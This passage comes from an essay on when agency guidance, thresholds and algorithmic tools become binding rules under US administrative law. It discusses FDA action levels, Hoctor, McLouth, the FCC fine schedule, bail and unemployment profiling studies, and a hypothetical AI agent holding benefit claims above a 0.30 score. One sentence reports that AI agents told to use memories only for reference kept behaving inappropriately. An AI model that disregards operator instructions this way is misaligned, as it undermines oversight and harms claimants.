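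The judges relied mainly on FDA's own words. Under its regulations, an action level defined the contamination at which food "will be deemed to be adulterated", and courts had sometimes treated the choice between "will" and "may" as decisive. FDA also had a procedure for granting exemptions, which would be unnecessary if action levels were only statements of intent. In a 1981 notice, it wrote that food above 20 parts per billion "may not be shipped in interstate commerce". In a telegram to South Carolina's agriculture department, it warned that corn above the limit would be "subject to condemnation" if anyone shipped it outside an approved blending plan.

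The court was "convinced that FDA has bound itself". FDA had conceded at the hearing that it could hardly persuade a court to let it prosecute someone for corn below the limit. FDA had a good argument on the other side, because producers were not completely bound. To win a case against a shipper, it would have had to prove that the corn was adulterated under the statute, and a reading above 20 would not have been enough.

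This concession matters for thresholds in general, because a cut-off can bind an agency by protecting the people below it. Consumers benefit when FDA prosecutes a seller whose corn measures 25 parts per billion, so they are more likely to complain about corn at 15, which FDA had in effect promised to leave alone. Similarly, a claims office that always pays claims scoring below 0.30 has in effect promised to pay a fraudulent claim that scores 0.29.

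The consumer groups lost on one issue, blending, because FDA has discretion over whether to act against adulterated food and courts will not review that choice. The court also called its holding narrow. FDA could keep using action levels as true policy statements if it stopped giving them binding effect, and the judges recognised that written guidelines help officers in the field. The decision is hard to apply to accumulated rules, which have no wording, because nearly all the evidence against FDA was language. A court would have to infer from the agency's behaviour that such a rule is binding, as the D.C. Circuit did with an agency's computer model in *McLouth Steel Products v. Thomas* (1988).

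Judge Starr dissented on the action level and wanted to return to *Pacific Gas*. His test was what an agency must prove when someone challenges its pronouncement. If the agency need only show that a person violated the pronouncement, it is law and should have gone through notice and comment, but if the agency must also justify it from the statute and the facts, it is guidance. FDA would have needed scientific evidence that the corn was adulterated, so on this view the action level had no legal force. Starr connected the test to the purpose of public procedure, which is to substitute for the debate a bill goes through before it can coerce anyone.

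Starr's test is easier to apply than a list of factors, but it works best when the agency has to go to court before it can do harm. A corn shipper can insist on that hearing, while a claimant whose payment is on hold has to start the proceeding herself when she is already short of money. Starr also admitted that action levels came "tantalizingly close" to being substantive rules, and found FDA's practice of granting exceptions to them particularly telling.

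FDA responded in 1990 by revising its regulations to treat action levels as non-binding guidelines for prosecution, though Open Casebook's *Community Nutrition Institute v. Young* describes them as still influential. It also created "regulatory limits", which are binding and go through notice and comment. However, courts may defer less to a threshold that an agency keeps as a guideline. In *United States v. Boston Farm*, a 1979 case about an action level, the Fifth Circuit found the argument for deference weaker when a threshold came from prosecutorial discretion instead of rulemaking.

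### Interpretive rules

An interpretive rule explains a duty that already exists. Federal regulations require mine operators to report certain lung diseases within ten days after they are "diagnosed," and operators had apparently asked whether an x-ray result counted as a diagnosis. In letters issued in 1991 and 1992, the Mine Safety and Health Administration answered that it did if the miner had a history of exposure to harmful dust and the x-ray rated 1/0 or higher on a 12-step international scale. If the first reader was not certified for the scale, the operator could get up to two more readings from certified readers, and the agency would accept the majority view. The agency did not ask for comments on the letters, and two industry associations sued.

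The D.C. Circuit upheld the letters as interpretive. To decide whether a rule has legal effect of its own, the court asked four questions, which LexPlug's study brief *American Mining Congress v. Mine Safety & Health Administration* summarises. If the answer to any of them is yes, the rule is legislative.

| Question | Answer for the x-ray letters |
|---|---|
| Without the rule, would the agency lack an adequate legal basis for enforcement? | No. The regulations already required operators to report a diagnosis. |
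| Did the agency publish the rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of binding rules? | No. It sent the letters to operators, contractors, associations and unions. |
| Did the agency explicitly invoke its power to legislate? | No. It presented the letters as explanations of its regulations. |
| Does the rule amend an earlier legislative rule? | No. It explained the word "diagnosed" and left the duty to report as it was. |

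The enforcement question is the most revealing. If a statute tells an agency to set standards but forbids nothing itself, nobody can violate a duty until the agency sets a standard, so that standard has to be a legislative rule. The mine operators already had a duty, and the letters specified when it applied. The court also rejected the argument that precision alone makes a rule legislative. An interpretation may draw "crisper and more detailed lines" than the text it explains, since otherwise hardly anything would count as an interpretation.

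Three years later another appeals court struck down a rule because of the number it set. Patrick Hoctor raised lions, tigers, cougars and ligers on a farm in Indiana. A fence surrounded the animals' pens, and a second fence enclosed the whole 25-acre compound. In 1982 a Department of Agriculture veterinarian suggested making the outer fence six feet high, and Hoctor did. The next year the Department sent its inspectors a memorandum requiring outer fences of at least eight feet for dangerous animals. Starting in 1990, inspectors cited Hoctor because his fence was two feet too short. A new one would have cost many thousands of dollars.

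In *Hoctor v. United States Department of Agriculture* (1996), the Department argued before the Seventh Circuit that its memorandum requiring eight-foot fences only interpreted an existing regulation. That regulation, properly adopted after public comment, required animal housing to be sound enough to contain the animals. The Department's lawyer argued that a six-foot fence has no structural strength between six and eight feet. Judge Posner rejected this argument, holding that a rule is interpretive only if someone could derive it from the existing text by a process reasonably described as interpretation. Nobody could derive eight feet from a general duty to contain animals securely, so the court vacated the order against Hoctor.

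### Whether choosing a number is legislating

Posner's reasoning applies to much more than fences. A duty of secure containment rules out a two-foot fence, but it does not determine whether the fence should be seven and a half feet high, or eight, nine or ten. Whoever picks the height must rely on something else, such as a value judgment, a hunch or a coin toss. Legislators may choose this way because they have democratic legitimacy. Judges avoid it, which is why they refuse to invent time limits for lawsuits. Agency officials who do it are legislating, so they should use the procedure most like a legislature's, in which the proposed rule corresponds to a bill and the public comments to a hearing on it.

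Posner added a practical reason. Some of the country's thousands of dealers faced having to tear down their fences and build new ones. Because the Department could have picked a different height with little loss of safety, it should have listened to dealers before setting the height.

The 0.30 cut-off is in one sense less arbitrary than eight feet, because it can be calculated from the weight somebody gives to a wrongful hold. But nobody could derive that weight from an instruction to stop fraud.

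One objection is that nobody can apply a standard without some number. An inspector who judges a fence too low has a height in mind, even if it varies with the animals and the terrain, and an AI agent that holds suspicious claims needs a cutoff for suspicion. If every such number needed notice and comment, an agency might have to wait years to enforce a general duty, or it might leave the number unwritten. An unwritten number would be worse for a dealer like Hoctor, who would learn the required height only when he was cited.

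Posner accepted much of this. Interpretive rules can contain numbers, especially in technical fields, and the mine safety agency had pointed to established medical criteria for reading x-rays. A number can also serve as a rule of thumb. If the Department had written that it could not imagine a secure fence below eight feet, and would presume a lower one insecure unless the dealer showed otherwise, its case would have been stronger. Its lawyer implied at the hearing that a moat or an electrified fence might have been acceptable, but the memorandum contained no such exception, and Posner would not let the lawyer add one in court.

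The objection therefore defeats the broad claim that every number is legislation, but not the decision itself. Posner complained that the rule was "flat", meaning that it applied whether or not it helped contain animals in a given case. This brings the law on interpretive rules close to the law on policy statements, because in both an agency is safer if its officials will listen to an argument for an exception. The 0.30 cut-off would be easier to defend if a caseworker could pay a claim at 0.35 after hearing why the claimant had moved. But it would still lack an outside standard comparable to the x-ray scale, since the score comes from the AI agent.

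### Rules of agency procedure

The exemption for procedure lets an agency organise its internal work without consulting the public. Its limits are clearest in a case about parole. In May 1972 three federal prisoners asked the United States Board of Parole to hold a public rulemaking on its criteria for early release. The Board had published these criteria for many years but had never invited comments on them. The prisoners sued when the Board failed to answer.

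The Board's guidelines listed nine categories of factors, divided into 32 sub-categories, with no formula for combining them. During the lawsuit, the Board issued more rigid ones. Officials placed each offence in one of six levels of severity and calculated a "salient factor score" from fixed items and weights, which put the prisoner in one of four groups. A table then gave a narrow range of months that a prisoner with that offence and score would serve.

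In *Pickus v. United States Board of Parole* (1974), the D.C. Circuit rejected all three exemptions the Board claimed. The guidelines were more than a policy statement because they substantially affected prisoners' chances of release. Even the list without weights was likely to focus officials on the factors it named at the expense of others. Officials could depart from the later table in special circumstances, but the court expected that they seldom would. The guidelines were not interpretive because they restricted the Board's own very broad power rather than explaining words in a statute. They were not procedural because the court limited that exemption to "technical regulation of the form of agency action and proceedings", which does not cover criteria for deciding whose claim has merit.

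The parole table is the closest thing in these cases to a modern risk score. The judges described the calculation as "purely mechanical." They objected that the Board had fixed the factors and weights before the public could comment, but expressly did not call the factors unfair or undesirable. Unlike the operator of an AI agent with accumulated rules, the Board had written down and published its criteria, so the prisoners knew what to challenge.

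The court gave one example of a clearly procedural rule, a regulation that merely set the order and formality of the Board's business. The Board's rules for parole hearings were harder to classify. They would lose the exemption if they were likely to lead to different parole decisions than alternative hearing rules would.

A rule for sorting and scheduling cases may or may not be procedural by that test. Taking claims in order of arrival is procedural. Sending claims above 0.30 to a second team that applies the same criteria within the same week probably is too. But if the second team takes two months, some claimants will give up, and the sorting rule will have changed who receives benefits. An agency could check for this effect by comparing the final outcomes of claims just above and just below the cut-off.

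The D.C. Circuit later put less weight on impact, since even a purely procedural rule can affect people's chances. In *American Hospital Association v. Bowen* (1987), it asked whether a rule includes a substantive value judgment, and it held that instructions telling reviewers which hospital cases to focus on were procedural. An agency could cite that decision to defend a rule that only selects claims for review. But a hold also stops payment, and the cut-off reflects a judgment about how much a wrongful hold matters, so a claimant could cite the same decision against the agency.

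### Why judges call the line blurred

The D.C. Circuit noted in the aflatoxin case that judges and scholars had described the distinction between legislative rules and guidance as "tenuous", "fuzzy", "blurred" and "enshrouded in considerable smog". The Act does not define the exempt categories, so courts have had to create tests, and these consider different things. In the aflatoxin case, Starr looked for legal force and the majority looked for real discretion, so they reached opposite results on the same facts. The parole decision depended on the effect on prisoners. Hoctor won because nobody could derive the fence height from the regulation, a test that does not depend on how much the rule affected anyone.

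Courts also disagree about what counts as evidence. The aflatoxin majority gave a little weight to an agency's own label for its statement, whereas Posner dismissed the agency's intent as "rather a makeweight". In 1986 Antonin Scalia, then a judge on the D.C. Circuit, suggested that the real dividing line was publication in the Code of Federal Regulations, which would be simple to apply. In the aflatoxin case, however, FDA had put only its general regulations on action levels in the Code and published the aflatoxin level elsewhere, so the court could draw no conclusion from publication.

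If an agency wrongly treats a legislative rule as guidance, a court can vacate the rule. The D.C. Circuit (2003) vacated an Environmental Protection Agency directive because it was a binding regulation issued without notice and comment. However, such a ruling may not help people whose cases an agency has already decided. When the Board of Parole asked about earlier decisions, the D.C. Circuit replied that its judgment did not invalidate them. A claimant who showed that the 0.30 cut-off needed public procedure might likewise have to challenge the hold on her own claim separately.

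Moving the line in either direction creates problems. Posner warned that heavy formalities would discourage agencies from announcing their interpretations, even though those announcements help the people they regulate. Starr recognised the opposite danger, that agencies would present binding rules as guidance to avoid public comment, and noted that a later challenge might not help much because courts deferred to agencies' readings of statutes. The Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). The change gives much less help to someone disputing a threshold than to someone disputing what a statute means, because the choice between 0.10 and 0.30 is usually a question of policy.

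## When guidance binds in practice

Nobody at the state agency has written that the 0.30 cut-off "will" apply, so a court asked to classify it could look only at what the AI agent does with claims. The D.C. Circuit has twice examined a series of past decisions in this way, for a computer model in 1988 and a table of fines in 1994. Both times, the agency involved insisted that its officials were free to depart from the model or table.

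### The groundwater model

At the McLouth Steel Products Corporation's plant in Trenton, Michigan, the air-pollution equipment on the furnaces produced a kind of sludge that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) listed as hazardous waste. A company can petition EPA to "delist" one plant's waste by showing that it lacks the properties that put that kind of waste on the list. McLouth petitioned in 1981. EPA refused in November 1986 because a computer model predicted that lead and cadmium from the sludge would contaminate groundwater.

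EPA's vertical and horizontal spread (VHS) model estimated how much groundwater would dilute each toxic substance in a company's waste before it reached a well. The inputs were the amount of waste and the concentration of each substance in the liquid that drained from it. EPA compared the resulting concentration with a health standard. The model used worst-case assumptions rather than conditions at the company's actual disposal site, since EPA reasoned that those conditions might change.

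McLouth sued, arguing that the model was a legislative rule and that EPA had never put it through proper notice and comment. EPA replied that the model was only "one of many tools". In the D.C. Circuit's *McLouth Steel Products Corporation v. Thomas* (1988), Judge Williams gave this reply little weight because EPA was describing the model for the purposes of a lawsuit. He cared more about how EPA had described it earlier, and most about how EPA had used it.

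EPA's earlier descriptions of the model were mixed on whether it was binding. EPA had written that the model's results were not necessarily the only basis for a decision, but also that the agency "will" use the model to predict contamination. It had promised to consider other factors if a company made a "compelling case" for them. Judge Williams thought this exception made the rule less rigid without bringing it much closer to a policy statement.

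EPA's treatment of objections was clearer. Another company, LTV Steel, had argued that the model miscalculated dilution for large volumes of waste and did not account for how metals become less concentrated as they move through the ground. EPA answered that it had made the model final in November 1985 and would not consider such comments. It told McLouth much the same, although it did respond to most of McLouth's points.

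EPA also cited four cases, out of about 100 final delisting decisions since it introduced the model, in which it had rejected the model's prediction. But EPA had not doubted the model itself in any of them. In three, it had corrected for faulty input data. In the fourth, the raw material at a treatment plant varied, so EPA delisted the waste on condition that the company run every batch through the model and treat or dispose of any batch that failed. Judge Williams reasoned that if a rule provides that B follows from A, an agency that declines to find B because A turned out to be false is still applying the rule.

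The same reasoning applies to the claims office. Suppose a claimant shows that the software confused her with a woman of the same name who had just moved. Her score falls from 0.31 to 0.22 and the AI agent pays her. The agent has applied the same cut-off to a corrected score. It would depart from the cut-off only if it paid a claim correctly scored at 0.31, because someone had argued successfully that 0.30 was too low or that the score was a poor guide in that case. If an operator reports that it overrides the system in 4% of cases, all of those overrides may be data corrections.

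EPA also argued that the model covered only six of the eleven factors in a delisting decision. The court answered that if a decision depends on two questions and the agency has fixed the answer to one, the agency has a rule about that question. By this logic, an AI agent that weighs twenty facts about a claimant but always counts a recent move against her has a rule about recent moves.

EPA's other defence was that it had invited comments. It had described the model in the background section of a notice about six companies' petitions, but had left it out of the summary at the top. The court refused to let an agency introduce a rule in "this crabwise fashion". McLouth's own chance to comment didn't fix the defect, because EPA was by then too closed-minded: "Consideration of comments as a matter of grace is not enough." McLouth also didn't have to prove that its comments would have changed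 the outcome, because nobody could know what effect they would have had while the question was still open.

The court sent the case back and told EPA it could either put the model through notice and comment or treat it as a policy and remain open to challenges, both to the model itself and to its use in each case. The judges accepted the second option because public comment is meant to give the agency outsiders' knowledge and keep it open-minded about its own rules, and real argument in individual cases can do both.

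*The Legal Aspects of Modeling*, training material that EPA later published, draws a narrower lesson. It recommends transparency and peer review, including a documented history of the choices behind a model. Those practices would have helped a company criticise the dilution formula. But EPA lost the case because it refused to hear LTV's objection to the formula, and an agency can still do that after documenting a formula thoroughly. Public procedure doesn't guarantee a good model, either. The same material describes a 1994 case in which EPA had properly taken comments on an air pollution model. The D.C. Circuit accepted the procedure but found EPA's use of the model for one chemical arbitrary, because EPA had shown no rational relationship between the model and the way the chemical behaves.

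### An emissions model and a table of fines

A year after *McLouth*, Representative John Dingell asked whether EPA should have held a public rulemaking for MOBILE4, a program that predicted pollution from cars and trucks. States were going to use it in their clean-air plans, so its estimates could affect how much pollution a factory was allowed to emit. In *B-220184.4* (1989), GAO, the audit office of Congress, declined to classify the program in advance. It said MOBILE4 would be a policy, exempt from notice and comment, if EPA answered challenges to it with an open mind in individual cases, but would be a rule if EPA treated it as binding.

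EPA had held three public workshops while developing MOBILE4. It accepted written submissions but allowed no prepared statements and kept no public file of comments. The American Petroleum Institute complained that EPA had not published a draft beforehand or considered the Institute's views. GAO thought the workshops might count as informal rulemaking and so meet part of the legal requirement, but only if EPA had also given reasoned answers to the significant comments. It was unclear whether EPA had done so.

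On this view, the legal status of software can change after its release without any change to the code. Whether a program is a rule depends on what officials do when someone objects to it, so an engineer cannot tell by reading the code. When EPA released MOBILE4 in February 1989, there was little evidence yet of how officials would respond to objections.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) can fine broadcasters, telephone companies and others who break communications law. It set each fine individually until 1991, when it issued a schedule of fines without public comment. The schedule gave a base amount for each offence as a percentage of the legal maximum. For a false distress call, for example, the base fine was $20,000 for a broadcaster and $80,000 for a telephone company. Officials could add 20–50% if the offender had made a substantial profit and take off 30–60% for good faith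 or voluntary disclosure. The FCC called the schedule a policy statement and repeated 12 times that it kept the discretion to depart from it. It had used the schedule in over 300 cases by the time the schedule came before the D.C. Circuit.

An association of telephone companies challenged the schedule in *United States Telephone Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (1994). Judge Silberman of the D.C. Circuit found it hard to imagine why an agency would publish such an exhaustive schedule if it did not mean to restrict its own discretion. He then went through the eight cases in which the FCC claimed to have departed from the schedule.

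In three of them, the FCC calculated fines exactly as the schedule required, then cancelled them because a new filing requirement had confused people. In another, it fined a ship's owner $50,000 instead of $155,000, but only because a separate policy excused ships whose certificates expire at sea. In three more, it charged the base amount and left out a possible increase, which the court regarded as a minor deviation. In the last, it charged $1,000 instead of the base amount of $8,000, but it might have been applying the schedule's own reductions.

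Here too, an official's refusal to listen counted against the agency. One man had told an FCC bureau that the fine in the schedule was unfair in his case, and the bureau replied that he should have raised this when the FCC issued the schedule. Yet when the telephone association objected to the schedule itself, the FCC told it to wait for specific cases. Judge Silberman called this "the agency hat trick", a way to avoid defending the policy at any stage. The court set the schedule aside. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Appeals court strikes down FCC guidelines fining broadcasters*, the FCC's general counsel announced that companies that had already paid would get no refunds, although the FCC could reconsider pending fines individually.

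The court's stated test was whether the agency intended to bind itself, which is awkward to apply to a cut-off that nobody intended. But the court inferred the FCC's intention largely from the schedule's contents and the record of cases. A court could draw a similar inference from the claims office's record if it were willing to treat persisting in a pattern as a substitute for choosing it.

### Measuring departures

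In both cases the D.C. Circuit was estimating a departure rate, the share of cases in which the decision-maker does something other than what the guideline or tool indicates. After *McLouth*, the definition needs a qualification. The count should include only cases in which the decision-maker accepted the inputs as correct and still reached a different result:

departure rate = departures with the inputs accepted ÷ all cases the guideline covered.

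| | Groundwater model | Table of fines |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | about 100 | over 300 |
| Departures the agency claimed | 4 (4%) | 8 (under 3%) |
| Departures left after the court's review | 0 | at most 1 (0.3%) |
| Highest true rate that fits this count, at 95% confidence | 3.0% | 1.6% |

The last row is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose officials are willing to depart in a share d of cases, and that the cases are independent of one another. The chance of seeing no departures in n cases is then (1 − d)^n. If d is 1%, there is still a 37% chance that 100 cases will contain none. Setting the expression equal to 5% and solving for d gives the highest rate that the evidence does not rule out:

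d = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n.

If an auditor checks 100 cases and finds no departures from the cut-off, the true departure rate could still be as high as 2.95%, at 95% confidence. In a state that decides 50,000 claims a year, a 3% rate would mean that 1,500 people successfully argued against the cut-off. To show that the rate is below 1%, the auditor would need about 300 cases without a departure.

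The D.C. Circuit read all the claimed exceptions instead of a sample, so there was no such doubt about what EPA had done. The doubt concerns how officials would respond to the next objection, or what an auditor can conclude from a sample. The formula also fits people better than software. If the 0.30 cut-off sits in a configuration file, the agent's 100 decisions are one setting applied 100 times, and an auditor would learn more from reading the file than from any count.

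The rate at which exceptions are granted is harder to interpret because most people never ask for one. If 100 claimants had payments held but only ten argued that the cut-off was wrong, those ten are the better test of whether objections are considered. Ten refusals in a row are compatible with a true success rate as high as 26%. Numbers this small are a reason to read the refusals as well as count them. In its decision on LTV's petition, EPA said flatly that it would not entertain the comments. Because of that statement, the decision was better evidence of a closed mind than the other 99 could have been without it.

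A low departure rate may also mean that the tool is right. Suppose that of 1,000 claims, 950 are obvious and 50 are close. A careful caseworker who judges each file independently might agree with the AI agent on all the obvious claims and 30 of the close ones, or 98% overall, while a caseworker who approves everything unread would agree on 100%. An auditor who draws 100 claims at random has about a one in eight chance of finding no disagreement from the careful caseworker. A sample of just 20 close claims would almost certainly distinguish the two, because the careful caseworker disagrees on 40% of the close claims and the other on none.

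Another method is to hide the agent's output from some caseworkers. The operator could give one group the files near the cut-off with the agent's recommendation to hold, and give a second group the same files without it. If the first group would pay 3% of these claims and the second 35%, the recommendation is changing about a third of the decisions. This doesn't prove that the caseworkers are deferring blindly, since the score may contain information that they lack and are right to use. To distinguish blind deference from reasonable use of that information, a researcher needs a setting in which people already have the prediction and then receive a recommendation.

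### How officials treat recommendations

Kentucky created that setting by accident. Court officers there could already tell judges over the phone whether a checklist rated a defendant's risk of missing court or being rearrested as low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law left the checklist unchanged but added a recommendation to release everyone rated low or moderate without money bail. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compares bail decisions before and after the change, using about 131,000 cases from 2011 to 2013. High-risk defendants, who got no recommendation, are the comparison group.

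Among the defendants with a recommendation, release without money bail rose from 31% to 46%, so judges still went against the recommendation in more than half of these cases. They only had to give the officer a reason, such as "flight risk".

Part of the rise may have come from judges who had not previously asked for the ratings, since the law also required judges to consider them. Albright estimated how common this was by using the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the rating changes but the recommendation doesn't. The results implied that judges had already used the ratings in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other 20%, Albright estimated that the recommendation itself raised release without money bail by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points for defendants near the cut-off. This was an increase of 30–40%, since only 16% of defendants just above the cut-off were released without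 money bail.

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects the judge from blame. In the model, a judge demands money bail when

m × c_m > d × c_d,

where m is the chance that the defendant misbehaves if released, c_m is the cost to the judge's reputation if that happens, d is the chance that a defendant who must post money stays in jail, and c_d is the cost to the judge of jailing someone. If the recommendation only conveyed information, it would change nothing, because the judge already knows the rating. But a judge who followed a recommendation can point to it afterwards, so c_m falls and more defendants go free. In keeping with this, release without money bail rose by about 15 points even for people with no risk factors who faced only misdemeanour charges, and a judge hardly needs a checklist to see that they are low-risk.

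There is weaker evidence that recommendations to be harsh work the same way. Albright offers anecdotes, such as that of a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for removal after someone released on low bail later killed. A recommendation to hold a benefit payment is harsh, so the Kentucky figures support a prediction about the claims office only by analogy. The analogy is still plausible, because a caseworker who pays a claim against the agent's advice will have to explain herself if it proves fraudulent, whereas few people will ask why she left an honest claimant waiting.

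Kentucky also shows a limit of the departure rate, which measures whether officials remain free to decide otherwise but not how far the guideline moves them. Judges there rejected the recommendation more than half the time, so it was not binding in any ordinary sense, yet it changed a great many decisions. The D.C. Circuit was concerned with this kind of influence when it looked at the effect of parole guidelines on prisoners. The influence also depends on where the cut-off is set. Kentucky's legislators set it openly, by statute, at 14 points on a 24-point scale, and Albright calculates that a cut-off of about 4 would have matched what judges were already doing.

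Agencies often respond to worries about influence with a disclaimer, as the FCC did 12 times. Wisconsin's supreme court requires a series of warnings whenever a court uses a risk score. Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021), in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*, tested these warnings on 878 Americans with jury experience, using fifty past cases with known outcomes. According to Max Planck Law's summary, the warnings changed participants' estimates of the risk and their confidence, but not their decisions on bail. Plainer language made no real difference, and neither did telling people how inaccurate the predictions were. The participants were not judges and nobody's liberty depended on their answers, but the result still gives a court some reason to ignore a label such as "advisory only" and look at the decisions.

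In Poland, officials followed a tool much more closely than the Kentucky judges did. From 2014 to 2019, job centres there used a 24-item questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. People in profile III, about a third of the total according to HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), had no right to the regular programmes. The software recommended a profile and the clerk made the final choice, but clerks had to justify choosing a different profile. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) reports that clerks changed fewer than 4% of profiles.

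The profiles' accuracy probably doesn't explain why clerks agreed with them so often. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur obtained the ministry's internal documents and found that it had adjusted the scoring formula to put 20% of people in the first profile, 60% in the second and 20% in the third. It had done no statistical analysis to match the profiles to people's needs. In 2015, after the law had passed, the ministry changed the target to 15–70–15, a change it expected to affect hundreds of thousands of people. A clerk who accepted the recommended profile was therefore applying a quota, probably without knowing it, since the ministry kept the formula secret.

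But the 4% figure may understate how often clerks resisted. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) reports that clerks critical of the tool were reluctant to overrule it openly but sometimes worked around it. Some chose questionnaire answers that would produce the profile they wanted. HIIG likewise describes clerks who treated the computer as the real decision-maker, others who treated it as one part of a wider assessment, and others who adjusted the profile to suit the unemployed person.

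In *McLouth*, EPA presented corrections of data as departures from its model, which made the model look more flexible than it was. The Polish clerks' workarounds had the opposite effect, because they disguised departures as data and made the tool look more rigid than it was. So neither the raw override rate nor the corrected one is reliable unless someone checks why the inputs changed. Signs of a disguised departure would include an answer that a clerk altered after seeing the recommended profile, or a cluster of scores just past a boundary. Even if the clerks were freer than the figures suggest, unemployed people gained little from it, because a clerk who quietly changes an answer never has to defend or revise the rule behind the profile.

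Officials may also give some scores more weight than others. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied verbatim transcripts of child welfare staff discussing cases. The staff paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle of the range. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm relied too much on old records and particular risk factors. If the cut-off lies in the middle of the range, an audit of only the cases near the cut-off could therefore miss the tool's influence, because staff may give weight only to extreme scores.

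Even a randomised trial does not establish a fixed rate at which people follow recommendations. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions* (2025) re-examines a trial of risk scores with judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, and argues that how much the judges respond to the scores depends partly on the trial's design. A rate measured in a pilot programme may not hold once every caseworker sees a recommendation on every file.

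The tools in Kentucky and Poland were checklists that added up points. An AI agent built on a language model can also write a paragraph explaining why a claim looks fraudulent, which a caseworker may find harder to dismiss than a number. Disclaimers can also do too little to change the agent's own behaviour. When Shao and colleagues told their agents to use memories only for reference, the instruction worked better than the Wisconsin warnings but left most of the inappropriate behaviour in place.

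### Why guidance binds without bad faith

Interviews with officials and the people they regulate suggest that guidance becomes binding for more ordinary reasons than the court opinions imply, where EPA and the FCC can look as though they called their rules policies to avoid public comment. *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (Parrillo, 2019) draws on interviews with 135 people from government, industry and campaigning organisations in eight fields of regulation. These interviews cover a good deal that case law misses, because only a tiny and unrepresentative share of guidance reaches a court, and most judges who do see it examine its wording more than officials' behaviour.

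Parrillo found that critics of guidance have a valid complaint, because regulated companies often face overwhelming pressure to follow it and agencies are sometimes inflexible. The pressure depends on the structure of the scheme. It is strong when a company needs approval before it can act, because arguing takes time and the agency can withhold the permit. It is also strong when a company deals with the same officials year after year and wants to stay on good terms, or when its own compliance staff favour following the guidance. It is weaker in fields such as workplace safety, except at large firms. A claimant who needs her benefit approved before she can pay the rent is in a similar position to the company waiting for a permit, but she has no lawyers and much less time.

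Agencies that refuse to depart from their guidance are usually responding to legitimate demands for consistency. Companies want their competitors to face the same treatment. Campaigners, journalists and members of Congress ask why one firm got an exception. Officials also fear that a single exception will lead to many more requests. An agency could in principle satisfy everyone by departing from guidance only for stated reasons that it then applies to similar cases. But it costs money to have staff evaluate each request, get approval from a senior official, record the decision and tell colleagues about it.

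Other causes are organisational. People hesitate to appeal over the head of an official they will meet again, and superiors have their own reasons to back their subordinates. Many officials don't intuitively grasp the difference between a rule and guidance without training. Some believe the guidance is correct. Parrillo concludes that the remedy is to reform institutions, and that accusing officials of bad faith will not help.

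Several of these causes would operate unnoticed in the claims office. If paying a claim at 0.35 takes a caseworker twenty minutes and a supervisor's signature, while leaving it on hold takes one click, the cut-off will bind in practice, even if the operator sincerely describes it as advisory. An AI agent might reduce some of this work, for example by finding earlier exceptions or drafting the record of a new one, but someone with authority would still have to decide whether the exception was justified.

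### Who has to remain free to decide otherwise

The usual test requires guidance to leave "the agency and its decision-makers" free to exercise discretion, and courts disagree about who that means. On one reading, the official who handles the file must have that discretion. In *Texas v. United States* (2015), the Fifth Circuit upheld an order blocking a federal programme under which some parents of American citizens and permanent residents could apply to have their deportation deferred. The government maintained that officers would judge each application individually. The court doubted this, partly because officers had refused only about 5% of applications under a similar earlier programme, though it acknowledged that people who expected a refusal were unlikely to apply. The logic of *McLouth* raises a further difficulty, because refusing someone who fails the programme's criteria does not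 depart from those criteria. The Supreme Court divided 4–4 on the case in 2016 and so did not resolve the question.

The other reading, which the legal scholar Ronald Levin has defended, applies to the agency as a whole. Superiors may order front-line staff to follow guidance strictly, as long as higher officials can still set it aside. Parrillo adds that those officials must be reasonably accessible to the people affected.

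In *Agency Control and Internally Binding Norms*, Nabavi-Noori (2022) studied manuals, court briefs and interviews from three federal agencies that handle employment discrimination, workplace safety and immigration. Officials at all three believed that guidance has to bind front-line staff to some degree, because otherwise superiors cannot supervise them or ensure that similar cases get similar results. Nabavi-Noori proposes that courts treat guidance's effects on staff separately from its effects on the public. Courts would consider whether the agency could have acted without the guidance, how much indirect pressure the agency can put on people, whether it has an internal procedure for contesting the guidance, and who the guidance was written for.

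The front-line reading matches most people's experience, since a claimant who never appeals deals only with the first decision-maker. But under it, a director could not forbid clerks to invent their own tests for fraud, which can be as arbitrary as any rule from above. The agency-wide reading avoids that problem, but it depends heavily on how easily claimants can reach the senior official, since an appeal that takes six months does little for someone whose rent is due on the first.

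For an AI agent, the agency-wide reading is more natural. Few operators would want an agent that could disregard its instructions, and a strict agent does less harm if a person can quickly reverse its decisions. However, that person must know which rule to reconsider. An appeals officer at the state agency sees a file marked "suspicious" and can check whether the claimant moved. She can't question whether the 0.30 threshold is too low, because nobody has told her it exists. She may reverse many holds after correcting the facts, and the agency may sincerely believe that its staff have full discretion, but they can consider only arguments about the inputs.

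## When unwritten practice becomes a norm

A court could find the 0.30 cut-off in the pattern of decisions even if nobody at the state agency knows about it. Several bodies of law let judges treat a settled, unwritten practice as a norm. Some help a person challenge the practice because it works as a rule that nobody properly made. Others help a person make the public body follow it.

Two claimants in the unemployment example would want opposite results. The woman with a score of 0.31 wants a court to strike down the cut-off so that somebody has to consider her claim. A man with a score of 0.22 received his benefit every week until the contractor lowered the cut-off from 0.30 to 0.10. He wants the old cut-off back, and if she wins, he loses the rule he is relying on. The state agency can tell both of them that it has no rule and decides each claim on its merits. Haim (2024) also uses an unemployment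 agency as an example in *The Administrative State and Artificial Intelligence*, and finds it unclear what would make an algorithm binding, and on whom.

### The immigration detention tool

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) gave a similar answer in a real case. The law requires ICE to detain some of the people it arrests for possible deportation while their cases proceed. For the rest, officers choose between detention and release, sometimes on a bond, money the person forfeits by not appearing. In 2012 ICE adopted the Risk Classification Assessment, software that scored each person and recommended an outcome. According to Koulish and Evans (2022), in *Punishing with Impunity*, the tool was meant to reduce detention by tying it to danger and flight risk.

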